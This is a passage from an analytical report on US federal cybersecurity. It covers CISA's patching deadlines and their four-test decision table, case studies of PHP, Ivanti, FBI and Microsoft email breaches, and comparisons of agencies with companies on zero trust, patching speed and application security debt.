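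We still expect agencies to do better on patching than on logging. CISA doesn't list a flaw until a remedy exists, so an agency usually only has to install something the vendor has already built. It rarely has to buy storage or rewrite an old application first.

Other organizations seem to have become slower since the Bitsight study. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and took a median of 43 days to finish. These figures cover organizations in general, so they don't show whether agencies also slowed.

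### The four tests of 2026

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2019 and 2021 directives with *BOD 26-04* (2026) but kept the catalog. *BOD 26-04* warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. It uses four tests to set each deadline.

- Exposure: can an outsider reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
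- Automation: can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in?
- Impact: does the attacker get total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw. Each agency has to answer only the first itself, because the same flaw may be on a public web server at one agency and an isolated machine at another.

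The four tests have 16 possible combinations of answers. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC security center, gives the deadline for each combination.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, in the catalog | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
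| Not exposed, in the catalog | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Exposed, not in the catalog | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, not in the catalog | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

"Triage" here means forensic triage, which is checking the machine for signs that an intruder has already broken in. A patch fixes the vulnerability but usually doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, as agencies learned from the Exchange attacks of 2021.

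The new rule is at least as strict as the old two-week default for flaws in the catalog, but looser for some others. Under the 2019 directive, an agency had 30 days to fix a high-severity flaw on an internet-facing machine. It may now have 60 days if attackers aren't using the flaw, can't automate the attack and would gain only partial control. Some flaws on internal machines can wait until the next major upgrade, which could be years away for an old system.

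This is a reasonable trade if it lets staff fix the dangerous flaws sooner. But the flaws that agencies can now defer are on internal machines, where an intruder who has already got in could use them to go further. CISA warned in 2021 about attackers combining flaws in this way. The directive partly addresses the problem by setting a deadline of 14 days or less once CISA adds a deferred flaw to the catalog, but that happens only after someone has been attacked.

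Like CISA's other directives, this one exempts national security systems, so the patching record is very weak evidence of how quickly agencies fix classified networks.

### Two flaws worked through

In October 2026 researchers disclosed two closely related flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 percent of websites, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The flaws could let an outsider run malicious code on a web server without logging in. The patch came out on October 21. CISA added the flaws to the catalog on October 26 and gave agencies until October 29 to fix them and carry out forensic triage, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*.

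Suppose an agency's public website runs a vulnerable version of PHP. The server is exposed and the flaw is in the catalog. Running malicious code on the server would plausibly give an attacker total control. Whether the attack could be automated is harder to judge. The security company CrowdStrike said that an attacker would have to adapt the attack to each target's version of PHP and the software around it, and that a universal attack was unlikely.

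The agency has three days to patch this server whether or not attackers can automate the attack, because the server is exposed and has a listed flaw that gives total control. For the same software on an internal server, the agency would have three days if attackers could automate the attack and 14 if they couldn't.

The directive also sets deadlines for flaws that CISA has not yet listed. If these flaws counted as automatable, an agency with an exposed server would have had three days to patch it. Counted from the patch's release, that deadline would have been October 24, two days before CISA added the flaws to its catalog.

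Attackers were faster than that. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the public announcement to exploit the flaws, and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Many may have been harmless probes, and CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by October 23. But the timing explains why CISA wanted agencies to look for intruders as well as install the patch.

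Three days is also short because PHP is often a component of other products. An agency may have to ask contractors and software suppliers whether they use it, and an incomplete inventory makes that search much harder.

The second example is a pair of flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets remote employees into an organization's network. Before Ivanti had fixed the two flaws, attackers combined them with a third to break into the devices. They stole login details and searched for administrator passwords and the recovery keys for encrypted disks, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026).

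One flaw lets an attacker who already has access to the device gain more control over it. CISA listed it on October 30 and set a deadline of November 2, with triage. The other lets a logged-in remote attacker upload files, and CISA gave agencies until November 13 for that one.

Employees connect to this device from home, so it normally has to be exposed to the internet. Both flaws were in the catalog. For a listed flaw in an exposed device, the table combines a three-day deadline with triage only if the attacker would gain total control. It sets a 14-day deadline only if the attacker would gain partial control and couldn't automate the attack. If CISA followed the table, it must have judged that the first flaw would give an attacker total control, and that the second would give partial control and couldn't be exploited automatically.

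Attackers used the two flaws together, so giving them different deadlines is odd. An agency could fix one by November 2 and still be allowed to leave the other open for 11 more days. This may not matter much in practice, since Ivanti has released updates for all the flaws and an agency that moves to a current version will probably fix them together. But it shows a limit of the method, which rates each flaw separately.

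Triage was also difficult because the attackers' activity could evade Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering, so a clean result didn't mean the device was safe. Rapid7, another security company, advised customers to save the device's memory and logs, where they could, before restarting it. An agency that hurries to install the patch could destroy the evidence it needs to investigate.

### Whether three days is realistic

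CISA argues that agencies can act faster on a few flaws if they stop hurrying over the rest. It analyzed one large agency, which it didn't name, and found that 1 percent of the agency's flaws would fall under the three-day limit, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. One agency is weak evidence for a rule that applies to more than a hundred. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA had discussed the new limits with a few agencies before issuing the directive.

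Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, was "dubious" that so many agencies could patch in three days. He also expected three-day deadlines to be frequent, and the October catalog entries support that expectation. In mid-October, CISA gave agencies three days to fix four flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). Including the two PHP flaws and the first Ivanti flaw, at least seven flaws received three-day deadlines in a little over two weeks.

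Beardsley and CISA can both be right. Even 1 percent of a large agency's flaws could mean an emergency every week or so, although each agency has to act only on products it uses. The catalog adds flaws that the 2019 limits did not cover. One of the Ahsay flaws, for example, had only a medium severity score, and the 2019 limits applied only to critical and high-severity flaws.

Lawyers at the firm Wiley, writing on Mondaq, called the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic." They also objected that the directive doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The objection about unlisted flaws seems too strong, because an unlisted flaw that meets the other three tests still has a three-day limit. The objection about flaws with no patch is more serious, because attackers exploited the Ivanti flaws before a fix existed, when no patching deadline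 could have helped.

The directive required agencies to start updating their policies at once and to revise their procedures within 60 days. They have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new time limits in full, although CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October. A notice from FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for agencies, applies the same December deadline to companies that sell those services.

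No results are public yet. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA must report agencies' progress every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of OMB and the national cyber director, and it will reconsider the time limits each fiscal year. The most useful figure it could publish is the share of three-day deadlines that agencies met, with exposed and internal machines counted separately.

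### A missed patch at the FBI

In September 2026, hackers broke into the FBI's jobs site and exposed sensitive details of thousands of employees. The stolen information included descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, the home addresses of people who handle human sources, and medical and psychiatric records.

Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, said a contractor had failed to install a patch "explicitly issued to secure the platform." Reuters' sources said the platform was Oracle's PeopleSoft, a human resources system, and that the contractor worked for Accenture, according to Cybernews' *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*. The FBI removed the contractor in October.

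Oracle had issued a security alert and fixes for PeopleSoft in June, the same day Google warned of a campaign against organizations that used it. If the hackers used the flaw from that alert, the fix had been available for about three months. Reuters did not identify the exact flaw and could not establish whether or when the site's operators had followed Oracle's advice, so the breach can't be counted as a missed KEV deadline.

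It is still a serious counterexample to the idea that agencies have mastered patching. As in the OPM breach, the stolen files were personnel records and a contractor was involved. An agency could meet nine out of ten deadlines and lose its most sensitive files because it missed the tenth. Averages such as Bitsight's are therefore a poor measure of how well an agency would resist an attacker who keeps looking for the one unpatched machine.

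Removing the contractor also doesn't explain why nobody else noticed. CISA's rules make the agency responsible for tracking systems that other companies run for it, and an automatic check should find missing patches even if one person forgets to install them.

### Websites, email and old equipment

Binding directives can also change how agencies set up their systems. In October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to make their email harder to forge and to encrypt connections to their public websites within 120 days. Encryption stops someone on the same network, for instance in a café, from reading or altering what passes between a visitor and the site.

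For email, agencies had to publish a policy known as DMARC. The recipient's mail server checks whether the agency authorized a message sent in its name, and the policy specifies what the server should do if the check fails. Agencies had a year to reach the strictest setting, under which the server rejects the message.

Publishing the policy is easy, since it is a short entry in the public directory of internet addresses. It takes more work to find everyone who legitimately sends mail in the agency's name, such as a contractor that runs a newsletter. If the agency misses one, other people's servers will start rejecting real messages. This risk is a strong reason to begin with a setting that only reports failures, and makes a year a fairly reasonable limit.

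The policy protects the public and other agencies more than the agency's own network. It prevents a criminal from sending a message with the tax agency's exact address, but not with one that looks similar.

In February 2026, CISA issued a separate directive on edge devices whose makers have stopped providing security updates. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, connect a network to the outside world. Agencies have to list the unsupported devices, report them to CISA, and remove them from their networks, according to *CISA Directive Seeks to Address Security Risks From Unsupported Edge Devices* (Edwards, 2026). If the maker still supports the hardware but the software is outdated, the agency has to update the software. Agencies also need a process for continuously finding such devices and tracking when support for them will end.

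The directive fills a gap in the patching rules, because a patching deadline is useless for a device that will never get a fix. Complying with it also takes more work than installing most patches. An agency has to buy, configure and install a new firewall, often during a planned outage, and may have to wait for the money. We therefore expect progress on this directive to be closer to the slow pace of logging than to the faster pace of patching.

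## Agencies and companies measured against each other

Federal agencies got their first order to plan for zero trust more than eleven years after Google began building its own version. Yet they are more likely than other organizations to patch a dangerous flaw by CISA's deadline. Agencies are far behind a few leading technology companies but much closer to the typical company, which is also slow.

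### Three measures of lag

One way to measure the government's lag is to count the years from when the first organization adopts a practice to when the government does. Another is to compare the shares of agencies and companies that use the practice on the same date. Researchers can also compare outcomes, such as how long an organization takes to fix a flaw or notice an intruder.

Comparing agencies with an early adopter, with companies in general, or by the harm from breaches can give different answers about the same practice. Suppose a bank gives all its staff security keys in 2015. The White House orders agencies to do the same in 2021, and by 2025, 70 percent of agencies have finished, compared with 40 percent of companies. The government is at least ten years behind the bank, because some agencies still haven't finished, but it is well ahead of companies in general. If the unfinished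 agencies hold the most sensitive files and intruders steal them, the government could still have the worst outcome.

Counting the years since the first company adopted a practice is a harsh way to judge agencies, because it compares the whole government with the fastest company. Comparing the share of each group that has adopted the practice is fairer, provided everyone defines it in the same way. Security outcomes matter most, but they also depend on who is attacking and whether anyone reports the attack.

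### Zero trust at Google and in government

Google calls its version of zero trust BeyondCorp. It began the project after Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google moved its internal applications onto the public internet and checked the user and the device before allowing access. In 2022, OMB told each agency to try this with one application.

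*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) publicly described the approach in December 2014. By May 2020, Google reported that most of its employees used the system every day.

| Year | Google | Federal civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Starts work after Operation Aurora | |
| 2014 | Publishes its first paper | |
| 2020 | Most employees use it daily | NIST publishes its zero trust standard |
| 2021 | | President Biden orders agencies to write plans |
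| 2022 | | OMB sets specific goals |
| 2024 | | Deadline for the first goals |
| 2026 | | Five of 22 large agencies have plans that fully meet the guidance GAO checked |

OMB issued its strategy about twelve years after Google started, seven years after Google's first paper, and less than two years after NIST's standard. Seven years is probably the fairest measure of how late the government was to begin, because agencies could not have copied Google's design before Google published it.

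The agencies' lag in finishing is harder to estimate. Google had most of its staff on the system by 2020. In 2026 CISA said that 90 percent of large agencies had started the work, which is a much weaker claim. On that basis, agencies are at least six years behind Google, and the gap is still growing.

But Google may have taken as long as ten years to reach most of its staff, and agencies have had a little over five since Biden's order. If each is timed from its own start, the government may not be slower. This comparison favors the government, since Google could have reached most of its staff well before 2020. Google also had to work out its own design, while agencies could follow a published one.

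### The typical company

Google is a poor guide to how companies in general behave. In 2014, Ward and Beyer wrote that virtually every company still relied on firewalls at the edge of its network. Data on specific weaknesses is more reliable than a survey asking companies whether they now have zero trust would be, because "zero trust" can mean anything from one new login tool to a complete redesign.

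Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers cloud accounts at third parties, meaning the suppliers and service providers that other organizations depend on. Some of these accounts lacked multi-factor authentication or had it set up badly. Only 23 percent of the third parties fixed all of these problems, although half of the individual problems were gone within a month. For weak passwords and badly set permissions, it took almost eight months for half of the problems to be gone.

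A company that leaves its cloud accounts without a second login check has not taken one of the first steps toward a system like Google's. But the 23 percent is the share of companies that closed the gaps Verizon's data revealed, not the share that use multi-factor authentication. It can't be compared with the federal login figures from 2015, which counted users.

Companies are also slow to patch. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations, which fully fixed only about a quarter of their KEV flaws in 2025 and did not fix another 16 percent on any machine. In a separate set of more than a billion scanning records, 35 percent of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025, up from 27 percent the year before.

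Part of the reason is that organizations had more to fix. The median had 16 flaws from the catalog in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The organizations in this data use commercial scanning tools, so they are probably more careful than average, and the typical company may do worse.

Verizon also found that 60 to 70 percent of cases were still open after a week, regardless of the year or the organization's maturity. This is a bad sign for CISA's new three-day limits, which cover only the most dangerous flaws but require a much faster response than most organizations have managed.

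Organizations can move faster when a flaw alarms them. Tenable (2025), a security company, compared average repair times for 17 flaws in devices at the edge of networks. Even the slowest industries took about a week to fix one flaw in Fortinet's FortiManager, a tool for running many firewalls from one place. The fastest industries took more than 260 days to fix each of two Ivanti flaws.

The ranking of industries also changes from flaw to flaw. Consulting firms were the fastest to fix two Citrix flaws, at 160 days, and the slowest to fix two in Fortinet's firewall software, at more than 260. Government was one of the three fastest sectors to fix a Cisco flaw, but it took an average of 116 days, and CISA had given federal agencies seven. That average may include state and local bodies, which had no such deadline.

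### Flaws in an organization's own software

Most patching figures cover products that organizations buy. Organizations also have to fix the applications they build, and the public sector does worse than average at this. The main evidence comes from Veracode, which tests software for security flaws. Veracode calls flaws left unfixed for more than a year "security debt".

Veracode (2024) found that more public-sector applications had these old flaws. Its *Public Sector State of Software Security 2025 Report* (2025) compared repair times and the share of organizations with old flaws, and described the public sector's shares as slightly above the overall averages. *Securing the Public Sector in 2026* (Veracode, 2026) contains those averages.

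| Measure | Public sector | All organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with flaws over a year old (2024) | 59% | 42% |
| Time to fix half of all flaws (2025) | 315 days | 252 days |
| Organizations with any flaws over a year old (2025) | 78% | 74% |
| Organizations with critical flaws over a year old (2025) | 55% | 50% |

The gap between agencies and companies is 17 percentage points for applications but only four for organizations. The smaller gap is unsurprising, since a large organization counts if just one of its applications has one old flaw. The application figure is more informative because it gives some idea of how widespread the problem is.

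Public bodies take 25 percent longer than average to fix half of their flaws. As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, that average includes both the public and private sectors, so the gap with private companies alone is probably somewhat larger. According to Veracode's *Public Sector Application Risk Accumulates as Security Debt Grows Across Government Systems*, a third of public-sector flaws are still open after two years, and 15 percent after five.

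Veracode's data has several weaknesses. It covers only applications that organizations tested on Veracode's platform, so it leaves out companies and agencies that never test their software. Veracode also sells tools for fixing these flaws and benefits if customers worry about them. Its 2024 study covered public bodies in more than 25 countries, so it can't show how US federal agencies perform.

Despite its title, the 2026 edition's main figures cover all of Veracode's customers, not the public sector alone. The time to fix half of all flaws fell to 243 days, but the share of organizations with old flaws rose to 82 percent and the share with critical old flaws rose to 60 percent. Old flaws were thus more common among Veracode's customers overall in 2026 than they had been among public bodies a year earlier.

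Veracode also compares the 243 days with CISA's patching deadlines and concludes that organizations are more than ten times too slow. This comparison is misleading because the deadlines are for flaws in the KEV catalog, while Veracode's figure covers flaws of every severity, many of which the organization's own programmers have to repair. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's chief security evangelist, told Cybersecurity Dive that organizations, both companies and agencies, don't set aside enough engineering time for these repairs because they are busy building new features.

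### Federal agencies and other governments

Most of these datasets treat "government" as one group, which can put the Treasury Department in the same average as a small town. The town probably has no security team and no one like CISA scanning its systems and setting deadlines.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), Bitsight's patching study, reports that about 35 percent of the million or more organizations it covered had at least one KEV flaw visible from the internet during 2023. Government as a whole, including state and local bodies, was among the more exposed sectors. But the federal agencies under CISA's directives met its deadlines more often than other organizations did.

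An agency can have more flaws than a typical company and still fix each one sooner, so both results could be true. Large organizations have more machines and therefore more chances to have a flaw. In Bitsight's data, about 85 percent of organizations with at least 50,000 employees had at least one, and many federal departments are that large.

Local public bodies often have very little money or staff for security. Surveys that Veracode cites suggest that 61 percent of US school districts pay for cybersecurity out of general funds, and that about three-quarters of schools have no dedicated specialist. A government average that includes such bodies probably makes federal agencies look worse than they are.

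### Breaches and the attackers behind them

Breach counts record security failures, but they show little about the risk to each organization unless we know how many organizations they cover. Verizon recorded 2,410 confirmed breaches in public administration in the year to October 2025, more than 10 percent of its total of over 22,000. Verizon's dataset also leaves out failed attacks and breaches that went unnoticed or unreported.

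Reporting rules make governments look worse than companies because, as Verizon notes, governments often have to report more types of incident, and in more detail. Many of these incidents don't involve hacking. Errors caused 31 percent of government breaches, and 88 percent of those errors were misdeliveries, such as a letter or email sent to the wrong person. That suggests about a quarter of government breaches were misdirected correspondence. Insiders were involved in 44 percent of government breaches but only 12 percent of breaches overall, and most insiders in Verizon's data make mistakes without meaning harm.

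The government data also comes from fewer contributors, so one can strongly affect the results, and the mix of contributors can change. In the 2020 edition, most of the data on public administration came from partners inside the US federal government, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

Governments also face different attackers than most companies do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* gives the share of breaches motivated by espionage.

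| Sector | Espionage as a motive |
|---|---|
| Utilities | 71% |
| Public administration | 33% |
| Retail | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 15% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% |
| Healthcare | 2% |

A criminal looking for money can often move on to an easier target, but a spy who wants a particular agency's personnel files has to break into that agency or one of its suppliers, and may keep trying for years. If a bank and an agency had identical defenses, we would expect the agency to lose more to spies, so comparing their breaches without allowing for this would be unfair to the agency.

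But utilities, many of which are private companies, had more than twice the government's share of espionage. The right comparison for a frontier AI lab may be organizations that spies already target, since a bank's record against criminals is weak evidence of how well a lab would resist a foreign intelligence service.

These percentages warrant some caution because Verizon bases them on breaches with a known motive, which were only about half of those in public administration. It also collected more data in bulk this year from large espionage and extortion campaigns, so a single campaign could have raised a sector's share.

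### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In 2023, the State Department detected an intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email service. Hackers associated with China had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, CIO Dive reported.

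When a user logs in to a cloud mailbox, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that the mail service accepts as proof of identity. The provider signs the token with a secret key so that nobody else can make a valid one. These hackers used tokens signed with a Microsoft key. They didn't need to steal a password, and a smart card would not have stopped them, because it protects the login, which they bypassed.

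The State Department detected suspicious email activity on June 15. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, a special rule known inside the department as "Big Yellow Taxi" set off alarms the next day. The rule analyzed a type of log that records when someone accesses items in a mailbox. Not every Microsoft customer had this log, so an agency without it could have been just as watchful as the State Department and still missed the activity.

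The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board then investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. According to CIO Dive, the board also found that Microsoft's corporate culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

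This is strong evidence against the idea that large technology companies are always more secure than the government, but weaker evidence that agencies are good at detecting intrusions. The State Department had a well-designed rule and the right log, but the hackers had already taken thousands of its emails. They also reached the Commerce Secretary's mailbox, so one department's success doesn't show that the whole government is good at detection. In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, a private company found an intrusion that nine agencies had missed.

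The case also shows that an agency can't fully control its own security once a company runs its systems. The State Department could decide who had an account, how they logged in and which alerts to write, but Microsoft controlled the key. Nothing the department did to its own network could have protected that key. One stolen or misused key could also expose many customers at once.

An agency could avoid this risk by running its own email servers, but it would then have to protect and patch them itself. That might only exchange one risk for another, since the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange exploited flaws in servers that organizations ran themselves.

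Agencies also depend on suppliers for services other than email. Verizon describes a breach of the Treasury Department in which Chinese hackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's cloud-based support service. Third parties played a part in 36 percent of government breaches, compared with 48 percent of breaches overall. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that agencies depend less on suppliers, because misdirected letters and other internal errors make up so much of the government's total.

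### What companies do not have to publish

Public audits show how many of OPM's systems failed the logging requirement and how many of its security controls fell short. Companies generally don't have to publish anything comparable, and they have good commercial reasons not to. An agency would therefore usually look worse than a company with the same weaknesses.

Companies rarely face the kind of outside scrutiny that Microsoft did. The public learned about its security culture because a government board chose to investigate. The review was only the third the board had completed since its creation in September 2021, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*.

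Secrecy can also make the government look better, because some of its most serious failures may be missing from the public evidence. Civilian audits don't cover most national security systems, and Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach its dataset.

Scans from the internet avoid part of this problem because Bitsight can observe agencies and companies in the same way, whether or not they publish their audits. But it can't see most of the weaknesses that auditors find inside agencies, such as incomplete inventories, missing logs and old applications that require only a password. Many companies might fail the same audits, but no public record shows how many.

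## Causes of delay, tested on defense and nuclear weapons agencies

Officials and auditors blame slow adoption on old systems, yearly budgets, slow purchasing, unfilled posts, divided authority, weak penalties, and scoring that rewards paperwork. Most agencies have all of these problems, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Comparing fast and slow work inside one agency helps, because the budget and staff are the same.

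The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, have more money than most civilian agencies and more reason to worry about spies. A state-run AI project would probably look more like them than like OPM.

### Old systems, budgets and purchasing

The evidence is strongest for old systems. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, said in June 2026 that the department still had mainframes and software tied to unsupported operating systems, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Pushes ‘Radical Transformation’ to Deliver Technology to Warfighters*. Such software is hard to secure because its operating system no longer gets patches, and moving to a newer one can mean rewriting the software. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a similar problem with medical devices.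 GAO reported that outside assessors found VA struggled to fix vulnerable devices quickly and to keep them secure throughout their working lives.

But agencies also leave gaps in newer systems. In June 2026, GAO published a review of eight cloud systems, two each at the State Department, the Transportation Department, VA and the Small Business Administration. GAO checked whether the agencies monitored the systems continuously, had incident response plans, and had clear service agreements with the cloud providers. Only three systems fully met all three criteria.

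GAO told VA to collect and review the activity logs of both its systems. It told the Small Business Administration to do the same for one of its systems, almost three years after the agency reached the top logging tier. The Transportation Department received no recommendations, so an agency can follow these practices. Eight systems are a small sample, but the age of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

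The contracts for three of the eight systems were also weak. They did not consistently define how well the service had to perform, how the agency would measure its performance, or how the agency could enforce the terms. An agency with such a contract has little basis for demanding that a slow provider speed up.

Yearly budgets cause the most delay when a new rule comes too late for the budget that should pay for it, as the logging rule did in 2021. They explain less of the delay in work that needs little new equipment. Greg Bird of CISA listed funding among the obstacles to zero trust in November 2026 but said agencies could do a lot with tools they already had, MeriTalk reported. An agency can also earn a good rating with a small budget. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allocated about $8.4 million to information security in fiscal year 2025, according to EPA OIG, which rated the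 agency's program effective.

Purchasing takes time even when an agency can avoid the usual rules. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's shared networks, wants a new system for managing identities and access across the Defense Department. In June 2026 it planned to use an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many purchasing regulations. In November it was still looking for a company to build a prototype (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Although the department already has older identity systems, DISA described the new one as the "critical first layer" of the department's zero trust design, which has a deadline less than eleven months later.

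Buying quickly can also create work later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department adopted a login technology so that staff could use Microsoft Teams. The technology met that need but may not suit the whole department in the long run, and the department will consider replacements under the new contract.

Some products sit unused after an agency has paid for them, and purchasing doesn't explain that delay. Ryan McArthur, a senior technology official at the Pentagon, asked suppliers in December to "help me consume the product that I've already bought from you," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* (2026).

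### Staffing and CISA's capacity

GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) describes a persistent shortage of cybersecurity and technology staff across the federal government. In an earlier review, officials told GAO that their difficulties came mainly from too little funding, trouble recruiting staff, and trouble keeping them. Low pay probably contributes to both the recruitment and retention problems, but these categories don't separate its effect from that of slow hiring or better job offers elsewhere.

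GAO made 23 recommendations to five departments in that January 2025 review. By March 2026, the departments had carried out one of them, at VA.

It is hard to test whether agencies with more vacancies adopt security practices more slowly, because many agencies don't know how large their security workforce is. Contractors do much of the work, and 22 of the 23 large civilian agencies had partial data or none on the size and cost of their contractor staff, according to FedScoop's *Cyber contractor workforce details a mystery to most agencies, GAO finds*. In 2023, OPM launched a dashboard to let agencies compare their workforces, but five of the six agencies that GAO asked about it weren't using it.

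GAO's 2025 review of five departments allows a rough comparison. It found that the Department of Homeland Security had fully adopted nearly all the recommended practices for planning its cyber workforce, while the other four had adopted fewer than half. Yet Homeland Security struggled to install CDM in its own offices, and in 2026 it still had not finished documenting its most important systems for zero trust. Good workforce planning does not appear to be enough to prevent delays, though a department can plan well and still have too few people.

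Agencies could cut some of the hiring delay. Davies described a DISA pilot in which candidates took a practical skills test and received interim job offers within days. Posts that need a security clearance would still take longer to fill.

CISA's staff shortage matters more than most because every civilian agency depends on CISA. It lost about a third of its staff after January 2025, and Bird acknowledged that the departures had made it less able to support other agencies. When the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed in February 2026, CISA had to furlough many of those who remained. By November, Bird said staffing was beginning to recover. CISA's October strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services while it rebuilds, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

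These staff losses cannot explain the older delays, because the logging deadlines and the first zero trust deadline passed before the cuts. The cuts are more likely to affect the next round of deadlines. With fewer people, CISA could also get worse at running the patching orders, which have worked best.

### Divided authority and weak penalties

The outside assessors found that VA's security teams didn't communicate or coordinate well with each other, and that separate organizations and manual work made it harder to respond to incidents. GAO's workforce review found a similar problem in several departments, where each component managed its own security staff even though OPM expected the department to manage them.

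The Pentagon and the military departments each run their own identity systems and their own systems for controlling administrators, even though the defense secretary can give orders to the whole department. If an officer with accounts in two identity systems changes jobs and only one system is updated, the officer keeps access through the other, and so does anyone who has stolen those login details. An application that serves two of these organizations must also accept logins from two systems that may follow different rules.

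A chain of command evidently does not produce a common network by itself. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, warned in November that the department would not be able to move fast enough without a standard design (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

Some of the variety is unavoidable because foreign allies, shipping companies and other partners need to use military systems but will never receive Defense Department cards. The department therefore links its identity systems to theirs so that each side can accept the other's logins. It recently made such a link with Canada for unclassified networks, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*.

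Weak penalties explain less convincingly why agencies adopt some practices faster than others. FISMA sets no fine for late patching or late logging, yet agencies have done much better at patching. Penalties may matter more for work that is already overdue. As of July 2025, VA had not carried out its inspector general's recommendations to keep its repair plans up to date and protect systems it could not fix on time.

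In July 2024, Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* reported that some Defense Department business programs didn't meet decade-old requirements to have an approved cybersecurity strategy. Two years later, three of the 18 programs that GAO reviewed still lacked one. This delay is harder to excuse because a program office can write a strategy without replacing a mainframe or buying storage.

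### Scores that reward documents

The EPA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) rated the agency's security program Level 4 for fiscal year 2025, based on 19 Level 4 scores out of 25. This was the highest rating possible because the OIG did not test for anything above Level 4. In the same audit, the OIG found that a tool meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the EPA's network did not block what looked like Social Security and credit card numbers, and that some people with important security duties kept their system access without completing the required training.

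The rating and the findings can both be correct, because the score combines many areas and one failed control has little effect on it. But an intruder trying to copy personal data would care much more about that control than about the overall score.

VA is a similar case. FedScoop listed it among the five agencies whose zero trust planning satisfied GAO in 2026. A year earlier, GAO had found that VA left two high-risk flaws unfixed for 17 to 21 months, although VA policy allowed 60 days. VA may have fixed them since, but a complete plan is weak evidence of how quickly an agency fixes flaws.

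Agencies may also grade themselves too kindly. GAO compared agencies' risk ratings for 53 technology investments with its own assessments. It judged 24 to be riskier than the agency had said and only two less risky, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* (2026). The ratings cover the risk that a project will fail to meet its goals, not the risk of a break-in, and the Defense and Commerce departments disputed GAO's recommendations. Still, agencies also grade themselves on zero trust, where they face the same temptation to be lenient.

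Scoring probably does more to hide delay than to cause it. It could cause delay if paperwork left staff little time for repairs, and the assessors did tell VA to move beyond "compliance activities." No audit discussed here measures how many hours the paperwork takes.

### Narrow orders and broad redesigns

The record on patching, logging and zero trust suggests a simpler explanation. Agencies act fairly quickly when an order specifies a task and outsiders can check the result, and they fall behind when one requires them to redesign their systems. VA is a good test because it had to do both kinds of work at once.

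A 2022 law required VA to get an independent assessment of its security. VA hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, in May 2023 and received the report in June 2024. MITRE examined five systems whose failure could severely disrupt the department and found 442 weaknesses, 29 of them high-risk. It also identified 11 broader problems with how VA managed security, such as outdated policies and technology that staff used without approval.

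| Work at VA | Total | Done by mid-2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the five systems | 442 | 379 | 86% |
| Actions on the 11 broader problems | 55 | 20 | 36% |

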